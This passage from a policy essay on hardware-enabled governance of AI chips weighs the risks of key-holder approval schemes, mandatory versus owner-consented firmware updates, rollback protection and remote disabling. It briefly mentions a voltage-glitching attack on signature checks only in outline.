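The certificate is a report that the owner controls. An enforced rule gives outsiders power over the chip if they can change the rule, and the proposal allows anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to have that ability. An owner could also make a promise to others by locking its own chips to a rule for a fixed period. The owner could not undo the rule during that time, but no outsider could tighten it or use it to stop the chips at will, so this would not be exceptional access.

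The third part of the report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses who should approve changes. In the basic version of the proposal, a few major states or blocs hold keys, and all of them have to sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after, for example, three months, and a chip without a current one locks down. This keeps everyone up to date, but it would also let a single state disable every chip by refusing to sign. The proposal therefore allows fewer key holders, such as a majority, to extend the existing rules.

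If one signature were enough to extend a set of rules, a state could publicly approve strict new rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority would make this harder, but if there were only three approvers, two could refuse to extend the rules until the third met their demands.

Unanimous approval would be a serious safeguard against one government misusing the system. The scheme would still be exceptional access, because the approvers are states and a chip's owner may be a company with no vote.

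David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, wanted permanent limits on future rules so that, for instance, no update could make chips report to the authorities. The 2025 report, which Dalrymple co-wrote, judges this infeasible for early versions. Somebody would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for software to recognise one in a proposed update, then put the definition in the bottom layer of firmware, where nobody could correct it later.

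Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to achieve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the hardware for verification, "with no mechanism for forced updates". Owners would then install only the updates that benefited them, so the rules could become looser but not stricter. That puts the boundary at compulsory updates, as in the example of the imaginary Malaysian chip.

### The power chip makers already have

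Chip makers sign the firmware, so supporters of a mandate can reply that makers already hold this power and that a law would only govern it. This is largely right, but makers appear to lack a way to make owners install firmware that slows or stops their chips. Nvidia says that it supports patching "with the user's knowledge and consent". Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* tells customers who use one protected mode to choose firmware version 1.7.0 because version 1.6.0 has a known fault, which implies that customers pick the version themselves. Petrie's plan for chips already sold relies on a law, easier export approval or the warranty to get owners to update, and none of these would be necessary if Nvidia could update the chips itself.

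Owners can therefore refuse an update, but they may not be able to reverse one. According to the H100 product brief that Petrie quotes, the chip has rollback protection, which stores the lowest acceptable version number in memory whose value can only increase. Once that minimum has risen to version 6, the chip will never accept version 5. For example, customers who use Nvidia's Secure AI feature with version 1.8.0 or later on its HGX Hopper systems have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to the compatibility matrix. Rollback protection protects owners against attackers who would reload old, faulty firmware, but it could also trap an owner who accepted a restrictive update without realising what it did.

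Nvidia could include a restriction in an ordinary security fix, because owners have to trust the company about what an update contains. Nvidia lists encrypted firmware among the security features it has added to its chips, and an owner cannot read encrypted code. Nvidia's assurance that its chips have no kill switches therefore depends partly on the company continuing to sign only harmless firmware.

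The latent power also has technical limits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that nobody can add location checks to chips that lack certain firmware to begin with, which excludes many chips now in service. A skilled owner might also resist. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, making the chip accept unsigned firmware. Nvidia says it has added countermeasures against such attacks.

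A mandate would mainly add compulsion, which makers do not face now. Someone would also have to write and test the disabling code, and a later government or a thief with the signing key could then use it without having to develop it.

Signing would also become routine. An authority that licensed a million chips every week would sign 52 million licences a year, whereas a maker signs firmware only when it releases a new version. The licence key could be separate from the firmware key, but a key in frequent use is harder to protect, as Green argued about phones. So although a mandate would not create the power from nothing, the baseline argument doesn't establish that the added risk is small.

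### What keeps a mechanism in its class

A reporting mechanism stays a reporting mechanism if the chip has no path for commands. A location check meets this condition if the landmark's message can only produce a signed reply. An expiring licence or a stop order would break the condition, because a message, or the lack of one, could then change whether the chip works. FlexHEG's secure enclosure closes one such path. It can destroy the chip's keys in response to tampering, but the design would separate this response from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

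Updates must also depend on the owner's consent, meaning that the chip keeps working if the owner declines one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that if nobody can force an update, nobody can make owners fix a security flaw. An owner who wanted to cheat a location check would have good reason to keep a faulty version of it. A verifier could ask each chip for a signed statement of its firmware version and give less weight to reports from chips with outdated firmware, but it could not stop those chips from working.

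Inspectable code lets owners and outside experts confirm that a device has no hidden command path and that its updates are optional, but it does not by itself limit anyone's power. A device might not match its published code, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing an open design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Nvidia's customers can read the code of its monitoring agent, but they cannot do either check on firmware that is encrypted and has a secret design.
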